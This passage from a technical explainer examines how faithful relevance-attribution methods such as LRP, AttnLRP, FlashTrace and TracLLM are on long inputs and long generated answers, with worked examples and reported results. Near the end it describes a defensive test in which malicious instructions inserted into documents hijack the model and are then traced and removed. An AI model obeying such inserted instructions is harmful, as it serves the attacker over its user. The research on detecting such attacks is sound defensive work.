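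The small share is also correct. If the token's value is 8 and every other value is 4, masking the token lowers the head's output by 2.4 when there are 100 tokens and by 0.06 when there are 10,000.

Noise is more likely to upset the ranking. If n irrelevant tokens get independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of them is roughly

$$\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

or 3.0 for 100 tokens and 4.3 for 10,000. A true source with a score of 3.5 would outrank all its rivals about 98% of the time in the short input and about 10% of the time in the long one. This too is only an illustration. The errors in a real map are neither independent nor normal, and they may shrink as attention spreads.

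Summing the scores over neighbouring tokens can help, but the size of the groups matters. Suppose the evidence is a phrase of five tokens, each with a score of 2, in an input of 10,000 tokens with the same noise.

| Unit | Evidence's score, in standard deviations of the noise | Typical largest score among the other units |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Phrase of 5 tokens | 4.5 | 3.9 |
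| Sentence of 20 tokens | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Passage of 100 tokens | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The phrase stands out from the noise only when the grouping matches it. Long passages are easier to read but can hide a short piece of evidence. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, also use units such as sentences, passages and paragraphs to trace an answer back to a long context. They report that existing attribution methods such as Shapley values do this less well, take a lot of computing time, or both.

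Another problem is attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the input, that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content. For example, a head might read three tokens with logits of 5, 2 and 0 and values of 0, 8 and 0, where the first token is the sink and the second holds the evidence. The sink gets 95% of the attention, the evidence gets 5%, and the output is 0.38.

CP-LRP assigns the whole 0.38 to the evidence because the sink's value is zero. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the logits to the keys, which gives the sink about −0.45 and the evidence 0.37. The negative sign is correct, because masking the sink would free its attention for the evidence and raise the output to 7.0. But the sink's score doesn't show which words the model used, and it makes everything else look paler when the largest score sets the colour scale.

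Long texts also tend to contain the same evidence more than once. If two of 100 tokens carry the same evidence and both have a logit 5 above the rest, each gets a weight of 0.38, for a total of 0.75. Masking one raises the other's weight to 0.60, so the total falls by only 0.15, while masking both removes the full 0.75. The same effect may have hurt leave-one-out on whole IMDB reviews.

### When low relevance on distant text is correct

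A model may simply make less use of text that is far away. If it does, a faithful map should give that text little relevance. Plain recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, are the classic case. A very simple one updates its summary by

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

If every input is 1, the first one contributes 0.39 to the final summary after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100. The ε-rule and leave-one-out both give exactly these scores, because the network is linear. The near-zero score after 100 steps therefore reflects how little of the first input the network retains, not a fault in the map, even if a reader expected that input to matter.

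*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes the same decay during training. The error signal in a plain recurrent network gives more credit to recent inputs, so the network tends to learn solutions that neglect information from far back. LSTMs reduce this problem with memory cells, which can carry a sum forward unchanged. They also use gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1.

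In an early test of LRP on LSTMs, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add two marked numbers in a random sequence or to subtract the second from the first. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the test sequences had 13 or 14. The networks solved the longer problems almost perfectly, so a good map should put nearly all its relevance on the two marked numbers.

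The table gives the share of absolute relevance on those two numbers, averaged over 50 networks per task. Spreading relevance evenly would give about 15%.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all relevance to the signal and none to the gate | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split between signal and gate | 54% | 42% |
| LRP, split in proportion to the values of signal and gate | 18% | 15% |
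| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25% |

Occlusion works on addition but fails on subtraction. Arras and colleagues suspect this is because the network was trained only on inputs with two numbers and handles an input poorly when one is removed. A removal test can therefore be a bad reference for judging attributions, even with a sequence of 14 steps and a network with one hidden unit.

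The successful LRP rule treats the gate much as CP-LRP treats attention weights, while the equal split is the rule AttnLRP uses for products. Later tests on a different gated architecture favoured the equal split, so the choice remains open for newer models. The arithmetic test shows that a good rule can still work on sequences modestly longer than those used in training. But it gives little evidence about the effect of length, because all the scores come from sequences of nearly the same length.

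### Finding a hidden passkey

The newer architecture is Mamba, a language model that carries a state from token to token, so its computing time grows linearly with text length. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues adapted LRP to it in *MambaLRP* (2024). They hold the parameters that control the state fixed during the backward pass and split relevance equally at the gates. On SST-2 sentences, the equal split gave a removal-curve gap of 1.98, versus 1.58 when they treated the gate as a constant.

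They then hid a passkey in a text made of repeated filler sentences and had the model complete the phrase "The passkey is". They used inputs of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and put the passkey at eleven depths. The model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so no input exceeded its training length.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the map by explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which compares the positions of the two tokens with the highest relevance to the position of the passkey. They chose two because the token just before the output usually ranked first and the evidence second. By this score, they found that the map accurately located the information the model used to retrieve the passkey.

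The experiment changes length and depth while keeping the model and task the same, so it isolates the effect of length. But the range is short by current standards, and the filler repeats the same few sentences. A number in a passkey sentence stands out from this filler much more than one clause stands out from a contract full of similar clauses.

A low score could also mean either that the map is wrong or that the model used a shortcut. In one example, the text began with an instruction to pass the key to room 6300, and the real passkey further on was also 6300. The model gave the correct number, but the map put relevance on the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model got the right answer from the wrong sentence. If so, the map was right. Changing the room number to 6400 while keeping the passkey the same would show whether the model had copied the room number.

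They also explained summaries of 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, using a much smaller Mamba model with 130 million parameters. For each new token, they recorded how far back the ten most relevant tokens were. Most were among the last few tokens, but some were spread throughout the text. In one summary, earlier dates in the text received relevance when the model wrote the year of an album's release.

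They interpret this as evidence that Mamba uses distant information. The album example supports that, but the distances alone are weak evidence because the top ten of 8,000 noisy scores would include some distant tokens even if those tokens did not affect the model's output. This analysis also did not measure the effect of removing those tokens.

Relevance on distant text does not show that a model has understood it, as a comparison of Mamba with two transformers illustrates. Llama 2, which was trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, seemed to use the whole input most evenly, but beyond that length it produced nonsense, such as one rare character repeated many times. Its most relevant tokens were mostly line breaks and the start-of-text marker. Llama 3 and Mamba relied more on nearby text, but they wrote sensible summaries and their relevant tokens were meaningful.

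### Does the method prefer certain positions?

Attribution methods may also favour some positions regardless of which tokens are there. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by training BERT and its successor ModernBERT to predict random labels for artificial sequences. Each sequence had 20 tokens, such as a random string of full stops and commas. There was nothing to learn, so the models did no better than chance, and an unbiased method should give each position the highest score equally often.

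The table gives the distance between the actual distribution of top-ranked positions and an even one, for models trained with ten random seeds. A distance of 0 means no preference for any position, and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | BERT, full stops and commas | ModernBERT, full stops and commas | BERT, 18 punctuation marks | ModernBERT, 18 punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
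| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token on full stops and commas but showed almost no preference on a mixture of punctuation marks. Position bias seems to depend on the method, the model and the data together, so no single correction would remove it.

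The model could cause part of the bias. A network with nothing to learn may still react more strongly to its first token, and a map that highlights this token would then be faithful. But the methods differ a lot on the same trained models, so the model can't explain all of the bias. Two common removal tests didn't help here. They gave every method a score close to zero because the models had learned nothing whose removal could change their output.

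Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognise statements about cause and effect, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each test text consisted of three sentences of the same class, and the test set included all six sentence orders. If position made no difference, the top-ranked token would fall in the first, second and third sentences equally often. For BERT, it fell in the last sentence slightly more often than that, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, the distribution was mostly more even.

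None of the six methods in the study was LRP, and neither experiment varied input length. The bias in AttnLRP or CP-LRP could be larger or smaller, and the bias over 20 positions can't be used to predict the bias over 10,000. Reordering the text is still a useful check for any long prompt whose meaning doesn't depend on the order of its parts. If relevance stays at the same position when the passages move, either the model or the attribution method is sensitive to position, and masking the text at that position shows which.

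### Real failures with up to 12,000 tokens

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applies AttnLRP to much longer inputs. The researchers collected a language model's incorrect outputs, found the first wrong token in each and picked a better alternative. They propagated the difference between the two tokens' logits, so positive relevance marks text that favoured the wrong token and negative relevance marks text that favoured the alternative.

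They used four benchmarks and models from the Qwen3 family:

| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures | Share kept | Mean input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions about form | 0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |
| GAIA2 | Acting through simulated apps | 4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |

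People read each map and judged whether it showed why the model had failed. If it didn't, they turned to an attribution graph, which shows how relevance moves between tokens from layer to layer. On IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2, they judged the map alone to be enough in most cases. On MATH, they couldn't explain a substantial share of the failures even with the graph, although the average input was only 116 tokens.

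In one of the readable cases, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. In its map, the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance. The word had clear negative relevance in the 4B model's map, as one would expect if that model took the ban into account.

In a typical case where the map is unreadable, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰, which begins 1.41, and after "1.4" it ranked 0 above 1. The prompt doesn't contain the result, so the model has to compute it, and even a perfect map of the input might show only that the model had read the base and the exponent.

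These results don't show that AttnLRP works better on long inputs than on short ones, because GAIA2 and MATH differ in task and the model that failed on GAIA2 was almost seven times as large. The researchers also let that model write out its reasoning before it answered, but turned this off on the other benchmarks. They checked the effect of this setting on 21 IFEval cases and got the same labels in 16, but that check doesn't extend to prompts of 12,000 tokens. The study shows that people can find interpretable maps at this length, but not whether more surrounding text would make the same failure harder to interpret.

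The selection of cases also favours success. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed. The researchers kept a case only if replacing this token with an alternative put the model back on a correct course. They found no such alternative for 68% of the GAIA2 failures. The remaining cases have a clear turning point. Failures that build up over many steps may be common in agent tasks and hard to explain with a map for one token.

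The case counts are small and not entirely consistent. The shares in the table imply about 55 usable cases for IFEval, 37 for MATH, 53 for EvalPlus and 51 for GAIA2, but an appendix lists only 21 for IFEval, 17 for MATH and 19 for EvalPlus.

Whether a map is readable is also partly a matter of opinion. Two annotators initially agreed on which of three outcomes applied in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases. There is no agreement figure for GAIA2, where a reader can construct a plausible explanation from thousands of scores.

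The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was low relevance on text that should have mattered. The researchers interpret this as the model giving too little weight to that text. On long inputs, the model may instead have used the text, with its relevance hidden among thousands of noisy scores. The comma case suggests how to distinguish the two. If deleting the instruction leaves the model's preference for a comma unchanged, the model was not using the instruction. If the preference becomes much stronger, the model was using it and the map failed to show this.

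### Masking the tokens that favoured the error

A masking test in the same study provides better evidence of faithfulness. The researchers took 60 randomly chosen failures from all four benchmarks and masked tokens in order of relevance until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Mean number of tokens masked | Failures in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
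| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The two LRP rule sets are nearly tied, and the differences have no error bars. Both did clearly better than the gradient.

The results pool all the benchmarks, so they give no separate figure for GAIA2, but they limit how badly AttnLRP can have done there. A mean of 1.7 over 60 failures comes to about 102 masked tokens, and each failure needed at least one. If 15 of the 60 came from GAIA2, the other 45 needed at least 45 tokens, which leaves at most about four each, on average, for those 15. Changing a prediction by masking four tokens out of 12,000 would be impressive if the tokens came from anywhere in the prompt.

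Success in the Mamba passkey test may not mean that the relevance maps found the tokens that caused the wrong prediction. The last few tokens before the output often have a strong effect on what comes next, and in this test the last one usually ranked first. A method that always picked the last four tokens might also do well, but the study includes neither that baseline nor a random one. Any change away from the wrong token also counts as a success, even if the new prediction is wrong too.

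AttnLRP's maps were also slightly more concentrated. Its ten highest-ranked ordinary tokens held 52% of the relevance on average, compared with 51% for CP-LRP and 44% for the gradient. These averages again combine prompts of very different lengths, and ten tokens are almost a fifth of a typical IFEval prompt but less than a thousandth of a GAIA2 prompt. A concentrated map may be easier to read, but that doesn't make it more faithful.

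The researchers left special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn, out of the colour scale because attention sinks often gave them very large scores. For 23 failures that the map alone did not explain, they measured the ratio of the relevance that reached the final position from the first token to the relevance from all other sources. The ratio was about 0.15 in the early layers and between 0.27 and 0.36 in later layers. In one MATH case, the first token accounted for most of the preference for the wrong answer, and the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. All 23 cases came from the three benchmarks with short inputs, so they don't show whether sinks take a larger share of the relevance as inputs grow.

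The researchers also tracked the IFEval failures across larger models and later training checkpoints of another model, Olmo 3 7B. As the preference for the wrong token weakened, relevance on the instructions, the request and the partial answer became more negative. The researchers regard this as evidence that the models improved for the right reasons. But much of the shift follows from the method, because the scores add up at least roughly to the difference between the two logits. When that difference becomes negative, the total relevance tends to become negative too. How relevance is divided among the parts of the prompt is more informative than the total. All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones could behave differently.

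### Keeping the evidence fixed and adding filler

Of these experiments, only the passkey test changes the length of the input while keeping the model and task fixed. Anyone who plans to rely on long maps can run a similar test with their own model and more realistic text:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly with a certain passage and incorrectly without it. This excludes answers that it knows from training.
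2. Add unrelated text to make versions of, say, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The question and the passage stay the same, and each longer version contains all the filler of the shorter ones. The filler must not contain the answer.
3. Put the passage near the beginning, in the middle and near the end.
4. At each length, record how often the model answers correctly and the logit of the correct answer.
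5. Compute the map for that logit and rank the passage among filler passages of the same length. Leave special tokens out of the ranking, but record how much relevance they hold.
6. Replace the passage with neutral text of the same length and record how far the logit falls. Do the same with a random filler passage for comparison.

The propagation rules, including any separate rule for position such as that of Bakish and colleagues, should be the same at every length. The explained token should also stay the same, even if the model's answer changes in the longer versions, because a map for the new answer would explain a different decision.

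The effect of removing the passage shows whether a fall in its rank is a fault of the map.

| Effect of removing the passage as length grows | Rank of the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays large | Stays high | The map still finds the evidence |
| Stays large | Falls | The map has become less faithful |
| Shrinks | Falls | The model uses the passage less, and the map may be right |
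| Shrinks | Stays high | The map overstates the passage, or other text can replace it |

Suppose removing the passage lowers the logit by 4.0 in a 500-token input and by 3.8 in a 32,000-token input, while the passage's rank in the relevance map falls from first to fortieth. The model depends on the passage almost as much in the longer input, so the lower rank is an error in the map. If the effect had dropped to 0.2, the lower rank would be reasonable.

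If removing the passage has a shrinking effect, the model's accuracy helps to explain why. If the model also starts to get the answers wrong, it is probably failing to use the passage. If it still answers correctly, it may have found the answer elsewhere, perhaps in filler that happens to contain a clue. Removing the passage and the suspected clue together would test the second explanation.

Filler between the passage and the question lengthens the input and moves the passage farther from the question, while filler before the passage only lengthens the input. Comparing the two versions at the same total length shows whether distance or the number of tokens causes the problem.

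The filler should also resemble the documents the user will rely on, because a map that works when the filler is repeated sentences may fail when it is passages on the same subject as the evidence. Repeated sentences are easy to ignore, while related passages compete with the evidence for attention.

Finally, each input length needs its own chance level. A random ranking puts the evidence in the top five 10% of the time with 50 passages, but only 0.5% of the time with 1,000. A 60% success rate is therefore much harder to achieve on the longer input.

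## Tracing a long generated answer back to the prompt

The relevance maps discussed so far each explain one score, such as a class logit or the logit of the next token. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so a 500-token answer comes from 500 predictions, each with its own map. Each prediction depends on the tokens already generated as well as the prompt, so a passage in the prompt can affect the answer indirectly, through reasoning that the model generates first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points this out for models that take both images and text as input.

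### Where the relevance stops

Suppose a prompt gives three numbers, a = 6, b = 3 and c = 1, and asks for their sum. The model first writes t = a + b = 9, then u = t + c = 10, and finally repeats u as its answer. If each step only adds or copies the numbers it reads, relevance moves as follows.

| Relevance of the answer | a | b | c | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the final token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
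| After passing u's relevance back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| After passing t's relevance back as well | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

LRP works backward through the computation that produced the final token. In that computation, u is an input with its own embedding, like any prompt token, and relevance that reaches an embedding stops there. The model chose u in an earlier prediction, and explaining that choice requires a separate map. Someone who stopped after passing u's relevance back would rank c first among the numbers in the prompt, although c contributed least.

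The first row is still a faithful map of the last prediction, because the model did copy u, but it doesn't show where u came from. In a real transformer, part of the relevance at a generated token's position continues back to the prompt, because by the upper layers the vector at that position contains information from the prompt.

Removal tests have the same problem. After deleting *a* from the prompt but keeping the written steps, the model can still copy the 10 from them. Measuring the effect of *a* requires letting the model write its steps again or recording how much less likely the original steps become.

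### How FlashTrace passes relevance further back

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with explaining long answers. First, explaining M generated tokens separately in a text of N tokens takes computation proportional to M × N. Second, the reasoning tokens absorb most of the attribution, so little of it reaches the prompt.

A pilot test on only one example illustrates absorption, using Qwen-3 8B on a task that requires finding several linked facts. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of evidence tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt fell from 26% to below 10%. The paper's main text presents both as AttnLRP results, but according to an appendix, the second came from a removal method.

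Their method, FlashTrace, reduces the cost by treating the answer as one target. In an attention head, source token j contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to target token i, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a vector that depends only on the source. For a span S of target tokens, the total is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}v_j = v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

so the program computes each vector once and only has to add up attention weights. FlashTrace then compares the source's total contribution Z with the sum Y of the target vectors:

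$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert Y\rVert_1 - \lVert Y-Z\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. If Y is (3, 1), a contribution of (2, 0) scores 4 − 2 = 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) scores zero, because subtracting it would make the target larger. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token counted against the answer, whereas LRP can. A source that contributes (2, 0) to one answer token and (−2, 0) to another also scores zero, because the two contributions cancel when added. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't see it harm their results.

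To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the procedure with the reasoning tokens as the target, weighting each by the score it has just received. If $w^{(k)}$ holds the prompt's scores from round k and $\rho_k$ is the share that went to the reasoning in that round, the final scores are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1 w^{(2)} + \dots$$

For example, if the first round assigns 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second assigns 60% of the reasoning's share to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%. Pan and colleagues used one extra round in all their main tests, which would reach only c in the addition example.

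### Does it do better than AttnLRP?

Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with AttnLRP, but not with CP-LRP. The other baselines included information flow routes (IFR), which uses the same kind of score as FlashTrace but handles one target token at a time, and three methods that alter the input. The researchers used 100 correctly answered examples from each dataset except HotpotQA, for which they used 66. HotpotQA questions require combining several paragraphs, and MoreHopQA adds further reasoning steps to such questions.

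The first two rows of the table show how much of the known evidence ranked in the top tenth of the prompt. A random ranking would get about 10%. The remaining rows show the area under the deletion curve when the most relevant prompt tokens are removed first, so lower is better.

| Test | FlashTrace | IFR | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, chain of six variables | 66% | 20% | 20% |
| Evidence found, HotpotQA | 38% | 27% | 19% |
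| Deletion area, chain of six variables | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.338 |
| Deletion area, HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| Deletion area, MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.286 |
| Deletion area, MATH | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.368 |

FlashTrace did better than AttnLRP in every row, though only slightly on mathematics. On the variable chain, FlashTrace found over three times as much evidence as IFR, yet their deletion areas were almost equal. Deleting one link may be enough to break the chain, in which case finding the other links would barely change the deletion area.

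The extra round of recursion probably doesn't explain FlashTrace's lead. On MoreHopQA, the deletion area was 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one extra round and 0.133 with three. These results don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that recursion significantly improves faithfulness. They also built a slower, recursive version of IFR that traces every reasoning token separately, and its results are better evidence for recursion. Its deletion area was 0.116, compared with 0.146 for ordinary IFR, but it took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

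Treating the whole answer as the target seems to matter more. Explaining only the last token of the HotpotQA answers reduced the evidence found from 38% to 16% and raised the deletion area from 0.033 to 0.214.

The comparison may also be unfair to AttnLRP. Pan and colleagues had the baselines explain only the final answer, but the deletion test measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. This mismatch can't account for the whole gap, because FlashTrace without recursion also explained only the answer. They also divided each map by its sum over the prompt, which is harmless when scores are never negative, but AttnLRP's scores can be. Applied as written, the formula would turn scores of (3, −5), which sum to −2, into (−1.5, 2.5) and reverse their ranking.

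The main long-context tests used prompts of only 1,024 tokens. A later check on HotpotQA used prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and at that length FlashTrace still had the lowest deletion area (0.025, compared with 0.040 for IFR and 0.232 for AttnLRP). Pan and colleagues warn that the method works less well when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that formatting and connecting words can receive too much credit.

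A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the loss of signs. It accounts for the change in a fixed response's log-probability when prompt tokens are masked. Each token's score is the change in its embedding when masked, multiplied by a slope that the method propagates backward. This resembles gradient × input with a masked token as the reference point. In tests that hide a fact in a long text, *DeltaTrace* found between 5.67 and 24.33 percentage points more of the evidence than FlashTrace.

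### What each method costs

The GAIA2 prompts in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* averaged 12,374 tokens. The table gives the work needed to explain a 500-token answer to a prompt of that length.

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, single tokens | 12,375 forward |
| Leave-one-out, passages of 100 tokens | 125 forward |
| LRP, a separate map for each answer token | 1 forward, 500 backward |
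| LRP, one map for the sum of the answer's logits | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| FlashTrace with one extra round | 1 forward, plus 2 rounds that each cost about as much as a forward pass |

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the complete prompt and one for each part removed. The number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the answer, because one pass over the finished text gives the logits at every position. But each pass is slow on a long text. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 192 seconds to remove 100-word passages one at a time from a document of about 11,200 words. At that speed, 12,375 passes would take almost six hours.

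LRP can explain the whole answer in one backward pass because its rules are linear in the starting relevance. Starting from all 500 logits at once gives the sum of the 500 maps. LRP therefore needs the M × N computation only if the user wants the maps separately. As with FlashTrace, opposite effects on different answer tokens can cancel in the sum. The same approach would work for recursion, with a second backward pass starting from the logits of the reasoning tokens, weighted by their relevance. Pan and colleagues didn't try this with AttnLRP.

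FlashTrace's headline speed-up of over 130 times is relative to IFR. With 5,000 generated tokens and a prompt of only 100, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes. On the 4,096-token HotpotQA texts, AttnLRP was the fastest at 2.6 seconds, compared with 9.1 for FlashTrace and 12.7 for IFR. FlashTrace also needs a lot of memory if it stores all the attention weights. On a 4B model with 2,048 tokens, recomputing them as needed cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB but raised the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

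A graph of how relevance moves between layers costs more than a map. An ordinary backward pass gives the relevance at every position in every layer, but doesn't show which positions in a lower layer supplied it. Finding that out takes a separate backward pass for each position in the upper layer. The researchers behind *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* sped this up by processing several positions together:

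1. Run one backward pass from the output and store the gradient at every position.
2. Make B copies of the lower layer's vectors and run them forward to the upper layer.
3. In each copy, start from the stored gradient at a different upper position and set the others to zero.
4. Run one backward pass through all the copies, which gives the connections for B positions at once.

This takes n/B passes (rounded up) for n positions, instead of n. The table gives the time and memory with Qwen3-0.6B on one A100 GPU.

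| Input length | No batching | Batches of 4 | Batches of 8 | Batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 s, 4 MB | 0.08 s, 14 MB | 0.05 s, 28 MB | 0.02 s, 56 MB |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 s, 89 MB | 3.08 s, 333 MB | 2.67 s, 649 MB | 3.45 s, 1,290 MB |

Batching made processing 13 times faster for the short input but at most 2.3 times faster for the long one, and batches of 16 were slower than batches of 8. A long input probably keeps the processor busy even without batching. The 4B model took 10 seconds for 1,508 tokens in batches of 8. If the time grows with the square of the length, a prompt of 12,374 tokens would take about 11 minutes. The researchers reduced the work by skipping positions with very little relevance.

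### Searching by removal instead

TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, searches for the K passages that contributed most to an output, usually with K = 5. It measures how adding or removing passages from the prompt changes the output's probability, so it needs no propagation rules. If that probability covers the reasoning as well as the answer, the method also captures effects that pass through the reasoning.

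The search splits the prompt into groups of passages and scores each group. It then keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until each group holds one passage. With 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25 and needs about six rounds of at most ten groups each.

TracLLM runs this search three times, each time scoring the groups by a different measure: the output's probability with that group alone, the drop in probability when the group is removed, or a Shapley value, estimated by adding the groups in random orders. Each search scores its five best passages and gives the rest zero. TracLLM then doubles the scores from the drop measure and takes the highest of each passage's three scores as its final score. For the Shapley value, Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of the increases in probability from adding a group, because an average over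 all orders would dilute the effect of a passage that helps only when another is present. For example, "Bob is taller than Charlie" helps show that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the model already has "Alice is taller than Bob."

They tested the search by inserting the same malicious instruction five times into long documents. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

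| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, a linear model fitted to random subsets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |

Leave-one-out fails here because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Testing each passage alone works as well as TracLLM with about 1% of the computation, because a single copy is enough to produce the output. However, in a test with GPT-4o-mini where two inserted texts were effective only together, testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

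Removing the passages that TracLLM found also stopped most of the attacks. With three inserted copies on MuSiQue, the share of successful attacks fell from 77% to 3%. However, commands that override the user's question are easier to trace than ordinary evidence. Wang and colleagues also didn't include LRP in the comparison, and the gradient's poor result is weak evidence of how LRP would perform, because LRP did better than the gradient in most of the tests described earlier.

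### Shortlisting with relevance, then removing

Relevance is cheap but can be wrong, while removal measures an actual effect but is slow. A user can combine them by letting relevance choose which passages to remove. Neither Pan nor Wang and their colleagues tested this combination. The closest evidence is that masking about two top-ranked tokens was enough to change the wrong predictions in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. The procedure could run as follows:

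1. Split the answer into separate statements, as Wang and colleagues recommend for long outputs, and choose one to explain.
2. Compute one map for the sum of that statement's logits. If much of the relevance falls on earlier generated text, run a second backward pass from that text.
3. Add up the relevance within each passage of the prompt and shortlist the top ten. Include passages with strongly negative totals if the question is what counted against the statement.
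4. Replace all ten with neutral text of the same length. Record how far the log-probability of the statement and the reasoning before it falls, and compare this with replacing ten random passages.
5. Replace each shortlisted passage separately.
6. Run the model with only the shortlisted passages and the question.

For a prompt of 124 passages, this takes 13 forward passes beyond those for the map, while removing every passage one at a time takes 124. If removing passages together has a large effect but removing each one alone does not, they probably repeat the same evidence.

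The procedure never removes a passage that isn't on the shortlist, so an incomplete shortlist can mislead in two ways. If the prompt states a fact twice and the shortlist contains only one copy, removing that copy changes little, and the user may conclude that the fact didn't matter. If the answer needs two facts and the shortlist contains only one, removing it ruins the answer, so the shortlist looks complete even though the other fact is missing.

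Step 6 helps with the second case, because the model can't derive the statement from one of the two facts unless it already knows the other from training. For the first case, the user can remove the shortlisted passages and compute a new map, which may highlight the other copy. If removing the shortlist has little effect and the new map doesn't help find the source, a search like TracLLM's is worth the extra minutes. The user can also run the question without any of the passages to check whether the model knows the answer from training.
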